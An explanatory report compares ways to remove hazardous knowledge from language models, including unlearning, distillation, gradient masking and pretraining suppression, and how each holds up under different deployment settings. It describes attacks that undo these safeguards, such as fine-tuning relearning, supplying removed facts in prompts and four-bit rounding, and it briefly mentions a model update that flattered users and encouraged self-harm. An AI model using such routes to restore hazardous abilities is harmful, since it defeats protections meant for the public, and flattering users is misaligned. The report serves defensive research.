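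Lee and colleagues then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages, until almost no difference remained. A real unlearning method couldn't do this, because it wouldn't have a filtered model to copy. When they fine-tuned the copy on Korean, it still relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A model with random starting weights, trained to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

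The two copies had the same teacher and ended with nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. The copy that had once learned Korean still held enough of it to recover quickly. Even precise adjustments to its outputs didn't remove that knowledge from its weights.

### Why hidden knowledge stays behind

The obvious next step is to replace the ideal teacher with one that a developer could really make. Lee and colleagues took the bilingual model, suppressed its Korean with an ordinary unlearning method, and trained a student with random weights to copy the result. For each position in a text, the student minimises

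$$L = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$ coming next. The teacher's weights and activations don't appear in the formula. They affect the student only through the teacher's probabilities.

Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 tokens and the unlearned teacher gives each one a probability of 0.01% on Korean text. Its middle layers may still compute the right word, but the student is trained only on the teacher's output, where that word has the same 0.01% as every other. A teacher that had never been trained on Korean and gave the same flat predictions would train the student in exactly the same way. The student has no Korean ability of its own, so fine-tuning has none to uncover.

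The argument depends on the teacher's outputs not revealing the knowledge being removed. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that the secret ingredient in a chef's stew is anchovies. If the teacher reads a harmless sentence about the stew's tomatoes and gives "anchovies" a high probability as the next word, the student learns about the anchovies. Any hazardous text that the unlearning fails to recognise will leak in the same way, much as hazardous documents that a filter misses end up in the training data.

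In the experiments, students of unlearned teachers relearned much more slowly than the teachers did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a filtered model. How much distillation helped depended on the quality of the teacher. On arithmetic, it helped less after RMU than after a method that maximises entropy, making the model's predictions as uncertain as possible. RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, while the entropy method left 80% and 1.3%.

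The suppression step used less than 0.01% of the pretraining data as labelled examples. The student then trained on the whole corpus, including the Korean text, without labels. A developer can also redo the unlearning as often as necessary before training the student.

### Resetting only part of the model

A student with random weights needed as many training steps as the original model, so the fresh start saved no steps. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a partial reset, which they call UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). They unlearn the subject, damage the weights of the unlearned model, and then repair the damaged model by distillation from the undamaged one. The damage follows

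$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 that draws noise of 0.2 becomes $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.212$. With both settings at 1, nothing of the old model remains. The noise matters less than the shrinking, which worked even without it.

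The repair stopped when the student reached 95% of its teacher's performance on the retain domain, or after one pass over the pretraining data. To measure the benefit, Lee and colleagues placed each model on a scale between ordinary unlearning and filtering:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearn}}}{P_{\text{filter}} - P_{\text{unlearn}}},$$

where $P$ is performance on the forget domain after a relearning attack. If the attack brings an unlearned model back to 80% on multiplication, a filtered model to 50% and an UNDO model to 65%, the UNDO model's robustness is $(65-80)/(50-80) = 0.5$.

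At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's robustness with 60% to 80% of the training steps. On the language task, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the steps, so reaching half of the filtered model's robustness would take about 30% to 40% of a run. A light reset with $\alpha = 0.2$ helped on that task, but arithmetic needed $\alpha = 0.55$ or higher for a meaningful benefit.

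These percentages probably understate the computation required. The teacher also has to process the text in each distillation step, and Glarou and Jaggi estimate that an extra pass through a model of equal size adds about a third to the computation of a training step. If each step covers the same amount of text, 60% to 80% of pretraining's steps would take 80% to 107% of its computation. The strongest version of UNDO might then save very little besides the labels compared with pretraining again.

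It also reduces some of the abilities the model is meant to keep. The arithmetic teacher had already fallen from 87.5% to 79.5% on addition and subtraction, and a student that stops training at 95% of the teacher's score could end up at about 76%.

### How far the distillation results reach

Lee and colleagues attacked every model for 500 steps at ten learning rates and reported the worst case. The attack on the language models used about 8 million tokens, compared with the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models. But it was about seven times larger as a share of pretraining (0.4% against 0.06%). The choice of subjects is therefore a bigger weakness of the test than the length of the attack. Korean made up half of the pretraining text and shares few words with English, so an unlearning method can recognise it easily. Hazardous biology, by contrast, is a tiny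 share of the web and overlaps with ordinary biology.

The only test on hazardous subjects used Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues used RMU or entropy maximisation to unlearn biology and cybersecurity from it, then applied UNDO with $\alpha = 0.25$. The resulting model relearned more slowly than the model that was only unlearned, but it scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Other methods, such as SAM, offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general knowledge.

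The researchers attribute this result to too little repair. They could distil on only 300 million tokens, 0.015% of what Google had used for pretraining, and they didn't have Google's data. That wasn't enough to repair a more heavily damaged model. MMLU accuracy fell from 55% before the procedure to 49% with $\alpha = 0.25$, 37% with $\alpha = 0.35$ and 25%, the level of random guessing, with $\alpha = 0.6$. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it with a full-sized repair.

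A partly reset student raises another doubt because it starts close to its teacher, which may make it more prone to "subliminal learning", where a teacher with a preference for some animal passes it on through text that never mentions the animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that this works mainly when both models start from the same weights, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) discusses a theory that predicts it whenever the student starts close enough to the teacher. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found the effect even between models that differed in starting weights, training text, size and architecture, so a student with fresh weights may be affected too. These results concern simple preferences. A whole field of science would be much harder to pass on through unrelated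 text, and Lee and colleagues' relearning tests would have shown it if much had been passed on.

### Building in a part that can be deleted

A developer planning a new model can prepare for removal by steering hazardous knowledge into parameters it can later delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed this in *Gradient Routing* (2024). During training, each piece of text produces gradients, the adjustments that would make the model predict that text better. Their method blocks some of these adjustments based on the text's subject, to control which parts of the network each text changes.

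*Beyond Data Filtering* refines the idea with a method called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves a small part of every layer for the hazardous subject, for example one of 32 attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) and 64 of 4,096 neurons. Training on text labelled as hazardous adjusts only the reserved part. For some of the harmless text, the training program switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. Training on all other text adjusts the whole model as usual. At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

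The main advantage of this method over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved part has specialised, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly adjusts that part too. In a bilingual test with Spanish as the subject to remove, the rest of the model learned about as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. That is a leak of 0.7%, compared with 100% for a filter. The leak also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

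In the more realistic test, researchers removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They fine-tuned each model on an even mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover (millions) |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 |
| Filter that removes biology articles | 85 |
| Filter that also removes medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 |
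| SGTM | 92 |

SGTM matched the stricter filter and kept more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences, but it left the model slightly worse at everything else, as if it had lost about 5% of its pretraining computation. Part of its resistance to fine-tuning may come from that general weakness. When the researchers compared it with a filtered model that had been trained less and was equally good at general text, the later stages of fine-tuning looked the same for both.

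In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add separate modules to the network instead of reserving existing parts. Their 800-million-parameter model had one module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Removing a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject about as well as filtering did, and the removal resisted fine-tuning about as well. An unlearning method applied after training mostly failed to withstand the same fine-tuning attack, which used only about half a million tokens. One pretraining run produced five versions of the model, one with only the common core and four that each added a different subject. Filtering would have taken five runs.

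They also hid the labels of half the training data. To compare methods, they estimated how much of the original training an ordinary model would need to predict the removed subjects equally well, which was 60% for their modules and 85% for filtering. The modules removed more than filtering did, but a model that performs like an ordinary one 60% of the way through training still knows something about the subject.

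Neither SGTM nor the modules can help with a model already pretrained in the usual way, because it has no separate part to delete. Even developers who use these methods have to choose the subjects in advance. If tests later reveal a dangerous ability that no module covers, the developer must use unlearning or start a new run.

*Beyond Data Filtering* mentions one related method that works on already trained models, Redirection for Erasing Memory, which moves unwanted knowledge into newly added neurons. It can handle incomplete lists of the harmful data, but that does not mean it can resist an attacker who retrains the model.

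### Suppressing the subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, is also applied during pretraining, but it doesn't reserve any parameters. They filtered medical documents out of the corpus, removing 20% of its tokens, and pretrained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. These steps used three to five times the normal learning rate. Since each one takes about as much computation as an ordinary step, the method adds only about 2% to the total, although it needs a third to a half more memory.

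The table shows the study's largest models, which have 1.03 billion parameters. The middle columns give the increase in loss on exam questions compared with an unfiltered model, so a high number is good for medicine and bad for the other subjects. The last column shows how much PubMed text an attacker needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on that kind of text.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Tokens to recover (millions) |
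|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 |

DETER took about 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering alone, and it damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than token filtering or RMU did. Its advantage over filtering grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters. The RMU row shows that adding unlearning to filtering helps little, but it doesn't show how unlearning alone compares with filtering.

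The attack still succeeded every time. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and the computing would cost about 5 cents at the rate estimated for the *Deep Ignorance* attack, scaled down for the smaller model. However, at 521 million parameters, the DETER model was still clearly worse at medical exams when it matched the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text. Glarou and Jaggi also continued the attack on the largest models to about 16 million tokens. The DETER model kept scoring lower on medical questions than the document-filtered model, but by the end it scored no lower than the token-filtered one, so it was no longer more resistant than token filtering.

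### What each option costs

The first three options below work on a finished model, and the others require training a new one. The figures come from different experiments, so they give only a rough ordering of the options.

| Option | Computation, compared with one pretraining run | Labels | Wanted ability lost | Resistance to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU or circuit breaking | Minutes on one GPU | Thousands of documents | A point or two on general tests, much more in nearby subjects | Usually dozens of steps |
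| UNDO, light reset | 0.015% of the text | A small forget set | About 5% on MMLU | Better than plain unlearning |
| UNDO, heavy reset | 60–80% of the steps | Under 0.01% of the data | Up to 5%, on top of the loss from unlearning | Matched filtering after 500 steps |
| Filtering | 100%, plus under 1% for the filter | An automatic label for every document | Little on general tests | From 1.5 to more than 10 times unlearning |
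| SGTM | About 105% | Tolerates missing labels | Slight, in all subjects | Matched strict filtering |
| Filtering with DETER | About 102% | An automatic label for every document | Slight in general, more in biology | 20 times filtering alone |

No option for a finished model takes between 0.015% and about a fifth of a pretraining run. A retrofit in that range would be attractive, since a developer might well spend 1% or 5% of the original budget to fix a dangerous model. The language results suggest that this would give a few per cent of filtering's resistance, and the arithmetic results suggest it would give almost none. A more targeted method could improve on this, because UNDO damages every weight equally, including those unrelated to the hazardous subject. A method that damaged only the relevant weights would need far less repair.

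Lasting removal is cheapest when a company already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, which is common because small models are cheaper to run. Unlearning the teacher first then adds very little to the cost. But the student has to start from random weights. If the company starts from a small model it pretrained on unfiltered text, Lee and colleagues' first experiment suggests that the old knowledge will come back quickly, whatever the teacher outputs.

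### Why timing matters

Glarou and Jaggi ran one comparison that nearly isolates the effect of timing. At 521 million parameters, they applied gradient ascent to the same medical documents either during pretraining or after it. When they applied it during pretraining, undoing the removal took 13.5 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone. When they applied it to the finished filtered model, with a penalty for changing its original predictions on other text, undoing the removal took only 1.06 times as much.

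In their experiments, suppression didn't have to start early in pretraining to last. Using models of the same size and the same number of suppression steps, they began suppression either at the start of pretraining or 60% of the way through. The late start made the model harder to retrain, with 16 times the resistance of filtering alone, though it did more damage to biology. The successful runs all included a lot of ordinary pretraining between and after the suppression steps, which may be what makes the change last. Each ordinary step can repair useful abilities in a way that doesn't depend on the suppressed ones, whereas a short retrofit leaves most of the network as it was.

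UNDO fits this account, because its long repair also rebuilds much of the network using a teacher model whose outputs leave out the unwanted subject. Filtering, by contrast, has to start early, because the model learns something from every hazardous document it trains on before filtering begins. Rathi and Radford found that delaying their token filter made it less effective.

A further experiment suggests that the damage these methods do at first is a poor measure of how long removal lasts. An optimiser keeps a running record of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi shared one record between ordinary and suppression steps. This raised the loss on medical text much more, by 13.8 instead of 0.75 in one small model. Yet the shared version took slightly less fine-tuning to undo, and nearly all of the extra loss vanished within a few steps.

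### What remains untested at frontier scale

None of these methods has a published test on a model close in size to the best current ones. The largest models tested had about 1 billion parameters for DETER, 254 million for SGTM and 5 billion for the modules, with a single training run at each of the two largest sizes. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation between modules.

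Even the cost of distillation is uncertain. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the small models needed 20% to 35% of their pretraining text to recover. The same share for Gemma-2-2B would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, at least 1,300 times what Lee and colleagues used. Their runs took about 7 hours on one H200 GPU, so at $5 an hour the distillation would cost roughly $47,000 to $82,000. But the small language model was pretrained on only 20 tokens per parameter, while Gemma-2-2B was pretrained on around 1,000. If the amount of text needed depends on the model's size and not on how much pretraining it had, 14 billion tokens might be enough, costing about $1,600. The two estimates are around 20% to 35% of a pretraining run and below 1%, and no experiment yet shows which is closer for a model that large.

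The timing results suggest another way to retrofit a finished model, which none of these groups has tried at any size. A developer could resume pretraining it on filtered text, with a suppression step about every 50 steps. In the closest test, Glarou and Jaggi trained small models on unfiltered text throughout and added suppression only after 60% of the run. This made medical knowledge harder to restore, though less efficiently than suppression combined with filtering. They suspect that a larger model might have room to keep the knowledge despite the suppression.

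## Which threats and which copies of a model a retrofit can reach

A retrofit changes only the developer's copy of a model. Other people may have copies that still contain the knowledge the developer wants to remove, and they may be able to train the changed copy further. Whether they can do either depends on how the developer has deployed the model, so the same unlearning run can be nearly as good as a new pretraining run in one setting and useless in another.

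| Deployment | Who can train the weights further | Can the developer replace every copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, prompts only | The developer | Yes |
| Closed, with customer fine-tuning | The developer, and customers on its servers | Yes, including each customer's version |
| New open-weight release | Anyone | Only before publication |
| Weights already downloaded | Anyone | No |
| Stolen weights | The thief | No |

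### Closed models that users can only prompt

When users can reach a model only through the developer's servers, the developer can replace it with another version, and no user keeps a copy of the old one. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version.

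A developer can also switch off a closed model. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored Fable 5 about two weeks later.

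A retrofit suits a model that outsiders can only prompt. Circuit breaking resisted prompt-only attacks about as well as filtering did, and outsiders can't do the fine-tuning that undoes it. The developer can also screen prompts and replies with separate classifiers, which users can't disable. If someone finds a prompt that gets past these defenses, the developer can adjust the unlearning and replace the model. A developer relying on filtering alone would have to wait until its next pretraining run to fix the problem.

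O'Brien and colleagues still see a use for filtering here. A developer may need a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. One kind rests on the model being unable to do the harmful thing, whatever anyone tries. According to several earlier papers, surviving many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence of this. Ordinary unlearning usually fails that test within dozens of steps, which weakens the safety case even if no customer could tamper with the model. The developer of an unlearned model would therefore have to argue that its safeguards stop users, but O'Brien and colleagues expect some attacks to get past prompt classifiers.

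### Knowledge that users bring in the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that unlearning can't control what a model does, because users can put the removed knowledge back through the prompt.

They describe concepts as combinations of simpler ones. In their example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Suppose a developer removes all knowledge of tigers. The model still knows about cats, size and stripes, so a user can define a tiger in the prompt and then ask about tigers as before. Removing stripes as well would prevent this, but then the model couldn't reason about zebras. In symbols,

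$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}),$$

where $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one and $\hat{X}$ the questions about the removed subject. With the right prompt, the unlearned model answers much as the original did.

The argument applies equally to filtering pretraining data, because a model trained on no text about tigers still learns what stripes are. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and replies while the model is in use. They concede that these filters have limits, because whether a request is harmful depends on its context and a user can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces. Training the model to treat a subject as off limits requires the developer to foresee the harmful uses, and a malicious user can learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

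Shumailov and colleagues offer an argument without an experiment, and their example, tigers, is an easy one. A user can define a tiger for a model in one sentence, but to get the model to reason about an advanced field, the user has to know which facts to supply. Web search tools make this easier because the model can find the text itself.

O'Brien and colleagues' "open-book" test, a set of 1,000 questions on biology abstracts, is a simple version of the problem. They designed the questions so that an expert should be able to answer them without the abstracts, while a non-expert should find them trivial with the abstracts but hard without.

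When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well, and only the models with circuit breaking largely failed. Finding an answer in a passage mostly takes general reading ability, which filtering leaves intact. Circuit breaking disrupts the model on hazardous text even when the user supplies it, so it can limit this use where filtering can't.

Shumailov and colleagues write that no unlearning method can keep knowledge out of a model better than never training on it. That seems right for knowledge, but a developer may care more about what users can get the model to do. On the open-book test, a model that lacked the knowledge was better protected with circuit breaking than without it.

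The disruption also affects people with good reasons to ask. A public health worker who pasted in an abstract about how a virus spreads would probably get the same poor answers as an attacker. It's also unclear how far the protection extends, because all the abstracts came from the collection of papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to define the subject. A passage in another language or style might not set off the disruption.

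### Combining filtering with circuit breaking

The two methods fail against different attacks, so O'Brien and colleagues also tested them together.

| Attack | Filtering alone | Filtering with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| 16 solved questions in the prompt | Some protection | Strong protection |
| Source abstract in the prompt | No protection | Strong protection |
| Altered activations, multiple-choice questions | Little protection | More protection |
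| Fine-tuning on biology papers | Lasting but incomplete protection | About the same, perhaps slightly better |
| Fine-tuning and source abstract together | No protection | No protection |

Safety engineers call layering safeguards defence in depth. Each layer misses some attacks, but the hope is that few get past every layer. If filtering and circuit breaking each stopped 90% of attacks and their failures were unrelated, only 1% of attacks would get past both.

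But an attacker can choose the attacks most likely to work. Fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking, and a passage in the prompt then supplies the facts that filtering removed from the training data. No model that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood the two together. The benefit of adding circuit breaking to filtering therefore depends largely on keeping the attacker from training the model.

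A developer with a finished, unfiltered model can add only circuit breaking. If the developer later pretrains a filtered model, it should probably still add circuit breaking, at least for a product that searches the web.

### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model on the company's servers. OpenAI is ending this service. Active customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027, according to an email that a customer quotes in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's forum. Other companies still offer it. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's blog, davevoutila (2026) wrote that current customers could keep training those two OpenAI models, and that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through their fine-tuned versions.

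If the company runs the unlearning after the customers' fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues proposed, it has to do so separately for every customer's version. Circuit breaking took 20 minutes on one GPU for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. At that rate, 500 versions would take

$$\frac{500 \times 20}{60} \approx 167 \text{ GPU-hours},$$

or under $700 at $4 an hour. Larger models would cost more, but testing would probably be a bigger burden than computing. The company has to check that each version has lost the hazardous knowledge and kept the skill that the customer paid for.

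Customers may also have made fine-tuned versions of the model before the company discovered the problem. According to the email, OpenAI will keep running fine-tuned models until it retires their base model. If a company in that position unlearned a subject from its base model, it would still have to treat or retire the versions customers already had. This is laborious but possible, because every version is on the company's own servers.

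Companies can also inspect the documents that customers upload for training, and this works better with a filtered model. To teach a filtered model dangerous biology, a customer has to upload text about it, which a classifier may catch. An unlearned model may recover the knowledge by training on harmless text, which a classifier isn't meant to reject. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have already carried out several tampering attacks through fine-tuning services. A company that offers such a service therefore has to either filter the base model and screen uploads, or unlearn every version after the customer has finished fine-tuning it.

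### A new open-weight release built on an existing base

A company that builds an open-weight model on a base model it has never published holds every copy until release, so a retrofit can reach them all. After release, anyone can try to undo the retrofit. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), researchers have used fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples to reverse techniques for making open-weight models resist misuse. The company can publish prompt and reply classifiers with the model, but Casper and colleagues point out that users can trivially disable them.

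Pretraining again would make the safeguard harder to undo, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives an idea of the cost for a model that people actually use. Training gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion parameters, took 2.1 million hours on H100 GPUs. At $4 an hour, that is

$$2.1 \text{ million} \times \$4 = \$8.4 \text{ million}.$$

The smaller gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times less compute. Both models needed far more than 20 minutes on one GPU, but a company with the resources to train a model once could train it again. OpenAI didn't have to decide whether to retrain, because it had already filtered hazardous content, especially about biosecurity, out of the pretraining data using the filters it had built for GPT-4o. It also used about half as much of several biology datasets as it otherwise would have.

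The release format can matter too, because rounding parameters to four bits restored most of the knowledge that some unlearning methods had hidden. OpenAI published gpt-oss with more than 90% of its parameters rounded to about 4.25 bits each, so that the larger model fits on a single GPU. A company that unlearns at full precision and publishes a rounded model therefore has to test the rounded version.

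A retrofit protects much less if the base model is already public, because an attacker can get the hazardous facts from the old base and use the new version for whatever it does better, such as reasoning. To prevent this, unlearning would have to keep the new version from working with those facts when they appear in a prompt, even after fine-tuning. Circuit breaking did so in the open-book test, but no tested method still did after fine-tuning.

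Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged deployment, in which a developer first gives people partial access and watches for unexpected uses. The developer can then change its safeguards or its plans before releasing the weights. After the release, a developer that relies on unlearning can no longer fix a mistake in every copy.

### Weights that people have already downloaded

OpenAI writes in the gpt-oss model card that once it has released the weights, it can't add safeguards or "revoke access". Casper and colleagues contrast this with the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI could reverse. When they wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models.

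If a developer finds dangerous knowledge in an open-weight model and publishes an unlearned version, anyone who wants the knowledge can keep using the old one. They don't need a relearning attack, a dataset or any skill beyond what it takes to run the model. The same is true if the developer pretrains a successor on filtered data. The successor may take far more fine-tuning to corrupt, but an attacker has no reason to use it. Against this threat, a new pretraining run costing millions of dollars achieves no more than a 20-minute retrofit.

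A company that switches to a safer version is less likely to accidentally give hazardous answers to customers who never wanted them. Filtering is better for this purpose because its effects survive ordinary fine-tuning.

The developer can also stop distributing the old version. Casper and colleagues think this can make a model much less accessible, though there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they have. Many open-weight models are also modified and redistributed several times, often across borders, so the old knowledge may survive in models with other names. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control when they publish weights, and that governments' export controls can still work afterwards only at the right chokepoints.

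An unsafe model that has already been published doesn't improve, however. As better models appear, attackers have more reason to want one of those, and the strength of the newer models' safeguards starts to matter. A developer that has published one unsafe model therefore still has a reason to filter the pretraining data for the next one, if the next one is much more capable.

### Stolen weights

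A thief who copies a closed model's weights can train them as freely as if the company had published them. How much unlearning helps depends on which copy the thief takes. A company that applies unlearning to a finished model will often keep the original, either to serve vetted customers or to redo the unlearning when a better method comes along. It may also have copies saved during training. Unlearning doesn't protect against the theft of any of these earlier copies, because they still contain all the knowledge it was meant to remove.

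Filtering avoids this if the company has never trained an unfiltered version. Pretraining a model with a removable part for virology does not avoid it, because the complete model exists on the company's servers before anyone deletes that part. A company that relies on unlearning could delete the original and every saved copy, but it would then lose the version for vetted customers and could not start the unlearning again from the original.

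Anyone able to steal a leading company's weights probably also has the resources to undo filtering or unlearning. A government capable of the theft may also employ biologists who know more than the model. Filtering still gives some protection, because the thief has to find the text that was removed, but preventing the theft probably matters more than the choice between filtering and unlearning.

### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

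The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice deals with most of these settings. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its safety chapter concerns only the companies with the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers over these models, including the power to recall them, begin on 2 August 2026.

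The *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they release and distribute the model. It doesn't define "sufficiently" by a number of fine-tuning steps or the cost of an attack in dollars. But because signatories must consider how they release the model, the commitment seems to require more of an open-weight model than of one that users can only prompt. Unlearning that survives jailbreaks but fails after a few dozen steps of fine-tuning might satisfy it for a closed model, but would be hard to defend for an open-weight one.

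The chapter lists filtering first among eight examples of safeguards, but illustrates it with data that might teach a model bad tendencies, such as reasoning that misrepresents how it reached an answer, and doesn't mention hazardous knowledge there. Because filtering is only an example, signatories can choose it, but the measure doesn't require it. Unlearning isn't among the examples, though it could count as changing the model's behaviour or fall under "other emerging safety mitigations".

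Under one recital, companies that can show equal or better safety by more efficient means are advancing the state of the art. A company could cite this in support of a retrofit if it could show that the retrofit works as well as filtering for the way the company releases the model. The same recital favours methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. This would count against RMU, because its test models lost much of their ability in introductory virology.

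If a model's risks turn out to be unacceptable, signatories commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling it "as necessary", adding safeguards and assessing it again. For a closed model, this could mean taking it offline, making it unlearn the dangerous subject and restoring access. The company can stop distributing an open-weight model, but a recall depends on people giving up their copies.

Signatories also commit to protecting their models from theft until they publish the weights or securely delete them. The chapter exempts any model less capable than another model whose weights are publicly available, since a thief could download the better model instead.
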